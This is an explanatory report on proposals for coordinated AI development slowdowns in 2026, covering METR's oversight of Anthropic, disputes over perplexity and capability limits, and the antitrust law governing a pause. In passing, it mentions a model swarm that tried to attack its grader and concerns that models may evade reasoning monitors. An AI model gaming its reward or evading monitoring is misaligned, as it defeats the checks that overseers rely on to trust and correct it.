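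In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that it was not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant that close to a client would normally have to withdraw. SE Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

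METR lacks the authority of a banking supervisor, which can impose penalties, because it can only publish. But if Anthropic sent the researchers home, everyone would know immediately, and a rival could treat that as a breach. Their presence therefore gives some protection against a company that openly changes its mind, but less against one that hides a project from six people.

Even complete access would not settle every question. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If people inside the company cannot agree on how much AI is accelerating its work, a rule limiting that acceleration will be hard to enforce. There are also no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see, how they report it or who pays them.

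### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay appeared on the same day as one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. This time Anthropic committed to slowing down. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

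A two-week wait would add little at the current pace. If each generation of models took 13 weeks to produce the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, to 15 weeks. If AI shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait would lengthen it by 50%, to six weeks. A fixed delay therefore has more effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei is most worried about it.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Each limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after developers had shown their safeguards were adequate. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin observed that they did not say where this limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. In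 terms of the payoffs, they described the promise to slow down but did not explain how anyone would raise d.

A limit on capability would make the leading company wait while the others caught up, whereas a limit on speed would let it keep its lead. OpenAI emphasised the limit on capability and Anthropic the limit on speed, at a time when many people thought Anthropic was ahead. Each company may have had good safety reasons for its preference, but they would have to settle the difference before they could sign an agreement.

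### The dispute over a yardstick

Companies that agree on a limit also need a way to measure how close they are to it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss.

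In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. He expected transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he was using natural logarithms. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expected those monitors to become less reliable.

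Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one. Companies that set a seemingly distant limit could therefore reach it before agreeing on how to check it.

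Davidmanheim (2026) objected on the day of the proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that different companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If OpenAI divides the passage into 100 tokens and Anthropic divides it into 130, OpenAI's model scores 0.91 per token, while Anthropic's scores 0.70 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text, and an outsider would need to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

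Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a limit on pretraining loss doesn't account for what a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more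 capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its score by adjusting how it trains a model or how it formats the test. The third was that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may earn them in ways its makers never wanted, as when the swarm in the Hugging Face incident tried to attack its grader.

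Kaplan's first objection is the best supported, because he could point to models that people already use. It is an argument against relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two men disagree less than the word "objections" implies. Kaplan wanted to measure general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, as METR had just found at Anthropic.

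Training compute, an older measure, also has problems. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at that level would have allowed those models, some of which were among the most capable in the world.

Kaplan's charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased November model. Both companies published the figures to help everyone slow down, but each now knew more about how close its rival was. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

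## Whether antitrust law lets AI companies agree to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together, four of the companies' customers sued in northern California to stop them. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok) have already agreed to slow down, and that the agreement breaks US antitrust law.

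### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly. They want a court to end the coordination and award treble damages (three times what they lost), which US antitrust law provides to encourage private suits.

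Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei proposed it in his 12 September essay, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, accepted it by publicly agreeing with him the same day. They say OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it three days later when he said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

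Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. This is harsh on Amodei, since people who ask whether a plan is lawful usually want to obey the law. But the companies will find it difficult to argue that nobody realized they might be making an agreement between competitors.

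The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to "private self-serving agreements" in which the companies decide how safe AI should be.

### What they would have to prove

The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Since the Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision of 2007, a complaint has needed facts that point to an actual agreement, because rivals often act alike without one. Praising an essay does not commit a company to following it, and no executive named a speed, a starting date or a model that his company would delay. Altman's reply welcomed federal safety requirements, which is a request for regulation. The weeks of private talks help the plaintiffs more, but companies can discuss how a slowdown might work without agreeing to one. Lehane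 did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to depend on Musk's public support for Amodei.

Courts have sometimes allowed complaints that rely heavily on public statements to proceed. In 2015 passengers sued the four largest US airlines, whose executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. The judge let the case go ahead, and two of the airlines later paid $60m in settlements. But those passengers had several years of flights and fares as evidence, while the AI subscribers sued before any company could have slowed down much.

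Timing also makes it hard to prove harm. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Suppose slower progress makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less for six months. Each subscriber loses $6 and can claim three times that, or $18, so 30 million subscribers could claim $540m. That total depends on the $1 figure, which nobody knows how to measure. An injunction is easier to get, because plaintiffs need to show only threatened harm.

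The companies' proposals of 30 November may have given the plaintiffs more material. However, Anthropic presented the delay to its training run as its own decision, with its own reasons.

The case was still at an early stage on 3 October, and no court had certified the subscribers as a class (Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). A judge in California has dismissed an antitrust claim by another group of ChatGPT users, who accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim concerned a supplier and its customer, so the ruling has little bearing on agreements between competitors.

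### The Sherman Act and limits on output

The subscribers are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1.

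Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies must then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with an agreement that restricted competition less. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering their reasons or effects. The Justice Department can also prosecute these as crimes, though it normally does so only when companies have colluded in secret.

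Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake half as much bread, the price of bread will rise even though no one agreed on a price. An agreement to slow down AI could have a similar effect. If the companies release one major improvement a year instead of two, subscribers will pay the same price for an older model. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, and that a court which saw it as a limit on output would hold it illegal per se.

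The companies could reply that they would not be limiting output in the ordinary sense. If Anthropic trained fewer models, for example, it could use the spare chips to answer more questions, perhaps at a lower price. The Supreme Court also reserves per se treatment for kinds of agreement that courts know well from experience, and no court has yet ruled on an agreement to slow AI's improvement.

The government has challenged agreements to hold back a technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly delayed equipment that would have protected the public, AI companies would be delaying a technology that might endanger it. This difference would help them only if a judge could take safety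 into account.

### Why safety is a doubtful defence

In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do low-quality, careless work and so endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

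Amodei's case for a slowdown closely resembles the engineers' argument, since he thinks competition is making AI companies move too fast. The companies might do better to argue that an agreement would improve the product for buyers. The Supreme Court has recognised that private safety standards can help competition, and some businesses might buy more AI if they trusted it more. But this argument works better for a common safety test than for a pause, because a pause would mainly protect the public, including many people who never buy AI.

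Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders. One antitrust expert disagreed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), warning that weighing safety benefits against lost competition is outside the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. If safety became an acceptable excuse, companies could also cite other social goals. A court may therefore refuse to consider the companies' most serious reason for slowing down.

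### From publishing research to a binding pause

The legal risk depends on what the companies promise one another. A company does not make an agreement by publishing its safety research, even if all its rivals follow the paper's advice.

Shared testing involves an agreement, but the agreement need not limit what the companies develop or sell. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies tested only released models partly because they feared regulators. They might equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from each other. Testing unreleased models would increase the legal risk, because each company would learn what the other was about to sell and could plan around it.

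Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett went much further in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers are then told, and they stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to organise a slowdown. In the mildest, each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk there because the companies have not agreed to anything. In another, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells the companies when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test can stop another company's work.

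Suppose three companies hire the auditor, and only the first company's model fails. If the contracts require all three to stop, the other two have to hold back models that passed. Each would probably have refused to sign unless its rivals signed too, and a court could treat the three contracts as one agreement. Apple lost a case of this kind over e-books, although it had signed a separate contract with each publisher. If each AI company had to stop only when its own model failed, the contracts would look much more like ordinary safety certification. But a company that stopped could still fall behind the other two.

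In the riskiest version, the companies promise one another directly that they will all stop under certain conditions. OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that is close to building AGI could raise a similar problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead points out that it also promised to start assisting the other project, which would presumably have to agree to the help.

### Why a reliable pause is easy to prove

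A pause works better if each company has made a clear commitment, can check what the others are doing and can punish a company that breaks its word. Felstead observes that the same features would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The subscribers in *Buist* have to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts, whereas a signed contract providing for inspectors and penalties would be direct evidence of one.

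AI companies that agree to slow down would have the same problem as a price-fixing cartel, since each member can profit by secretly breaking the agreement. Cartels therefore often exchange sales figures to detect cheating and threaten to punish it. An inspector who tells OpenAI that Anthropic has stopped training would likewise be showing one member that another is keeping the agreement. The inspector's purpose might be much better than a cartel's, but if the agreement is illegal per se, a court will not consider its purpose.

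The companies could reduce their antitrust risk by announcing their intentions without making an agreement. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Other companies have no contract to enforce, so they have to guess whether Anthropic means it. And if several companies made matching announcements and then all slowed down, a court might still decide that they had agreed. Without help from the government, the companies probably can't arrange a pause that is both reliable and fairly safe legally.

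### How the government could allow a slowdown

Felstead would prefer a law that requires companies to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. They would then be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another, so there would be no conspiracy to challenge. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

Congress could also relax an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes allowing restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if they are public, temporary and open to review. A company could then defend a pause in court, though it could still lose.

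In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower exemption, similar to a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Companies could share information and help one another against threats such as theft and distillation, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supports the bill and understands it to cover loss of control over AI as well (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

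The bill would probably not protect a pause, because it mainly covers information and assistance, and a company that relied on it would have to prove that it qualified. A related House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) required a company to prove that it had acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. A company that also saved money or kept its lead by slowing down would find that hard to prove.

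The FTC and the Justice Department could respond to Amodei's idea of a waiver by promising not to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still do so. Informal approval from the White House doesn't protect companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had agreed to buy up surplus petrol, and it held that tacit approval from federal officials would not have given them immunity. By the same reasoning, the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which doesn't limit the pace of development anyway, would be a poor defence in *Buist*.

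A company that wants a quicker answer can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. They could be faster, since in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days.

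The agencies could also issue new guidelines for all companies. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors explained which joint projects they were unlikely to challenge. The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough, because their general safe harbour covered only companies with a combined market share of up to 20% and excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

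### Who opposes an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be open to new ones. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is meant to last only until regulation arrives. His suspicion makes more sense if the exemption is permanent, because the companies would then have less need for regulation.

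The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes well beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei described. The administration calls the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want to keep out smaller competitors. An exemption could have that effect if the companies set a limit that suited models they had already built, or agreed on tests that a start-up could not afford. That would be less likely if the limit applied only to companies at the frontier and left the others free to catch up.

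In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a structure for safety talks between the companies until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed a special exemption, and several wanted guidance instead. One of them asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, but also recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. One respondent wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the leading developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear rules.

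The experts may overestimate how much agency guidance would help with a binding pause. An agency can explain how it would treat joint testing, which would probably make the companies feel safer, but it cannot overrule *Professional Engineers* or stop customers from suing. Guidance is useful for cooperation that is already fairly safe under antitrust law. A pause that companies could enforce against one another would almost certainly need a new law.

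### The European Union

European law would not make an agreed slowdown much easier. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement.

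Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 if, among other conditions, it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The EU also has an exemption for joint research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the exemption's reasoning that companies are most likely to make progress together when they contribute complementary skills. The exemption could cover joint safety research, but it fits a slowdown poorly because it is meant to promote progress. European judges have accepted some professional rules because they served the public interest, but in 2023 they confirmed that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.

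The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Each company has these duties whatever its rivals do, so the Act raises the minimum standard without any agreement between competitors. But it does not limit how fast a company may improve its models.

### Whether the law is the real obstacle

Fear of antitrust law has probably discouraged some cooperation. Just Security argues, for example, that it kept the companies from responding together to distillation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, long before it proposed a slowdown, so it did not invent the concern to excuse what it did in 2026. The companies' advisers have to consider the risk of years of litigation even when they expect to win.

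But the companies have cooperated a good deal without an exemption. They exchange security warnings and have tested each other's models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a joint standards body. By April 2026 those three were also sharing information about distillation. Altman said OpenAI could start work without waiting for Congress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, agrees that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. He thinks several existing routes offer them some protection.

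Antitrust law therefore seems a poor excuse for not repeating the joint tests of 2025 or for not agreeing on how to report incidents. It is a much better reason not to sign a binding pause, but the companies would meet other obstacles first. Even if Congress exempted them, they would still worry about China, and they would still have to agree on how to measure capabilities, what limit to set and who would check it. They had not settled any of these questions by early December 2026.

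The money at stake in a lawsuit is also small compared with what the companies say they fear. The $540m in the example above is about three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that believed a slowdown could prevent a catastrophe might accept that cost. An injunction would be harder to accept, because it could force the companies to end the pause, and each would then expect the others to resume racing.

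The companies could find out how much the law prevents by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on a modest plan, such as one where each company hires the same auditor and stops only if its own model fails the audit. A refusal would support their argument that they need Congress to act. Approval would leave them open to private suits, but they could no longer cite federal enforcement as a reason for not trying the plan.
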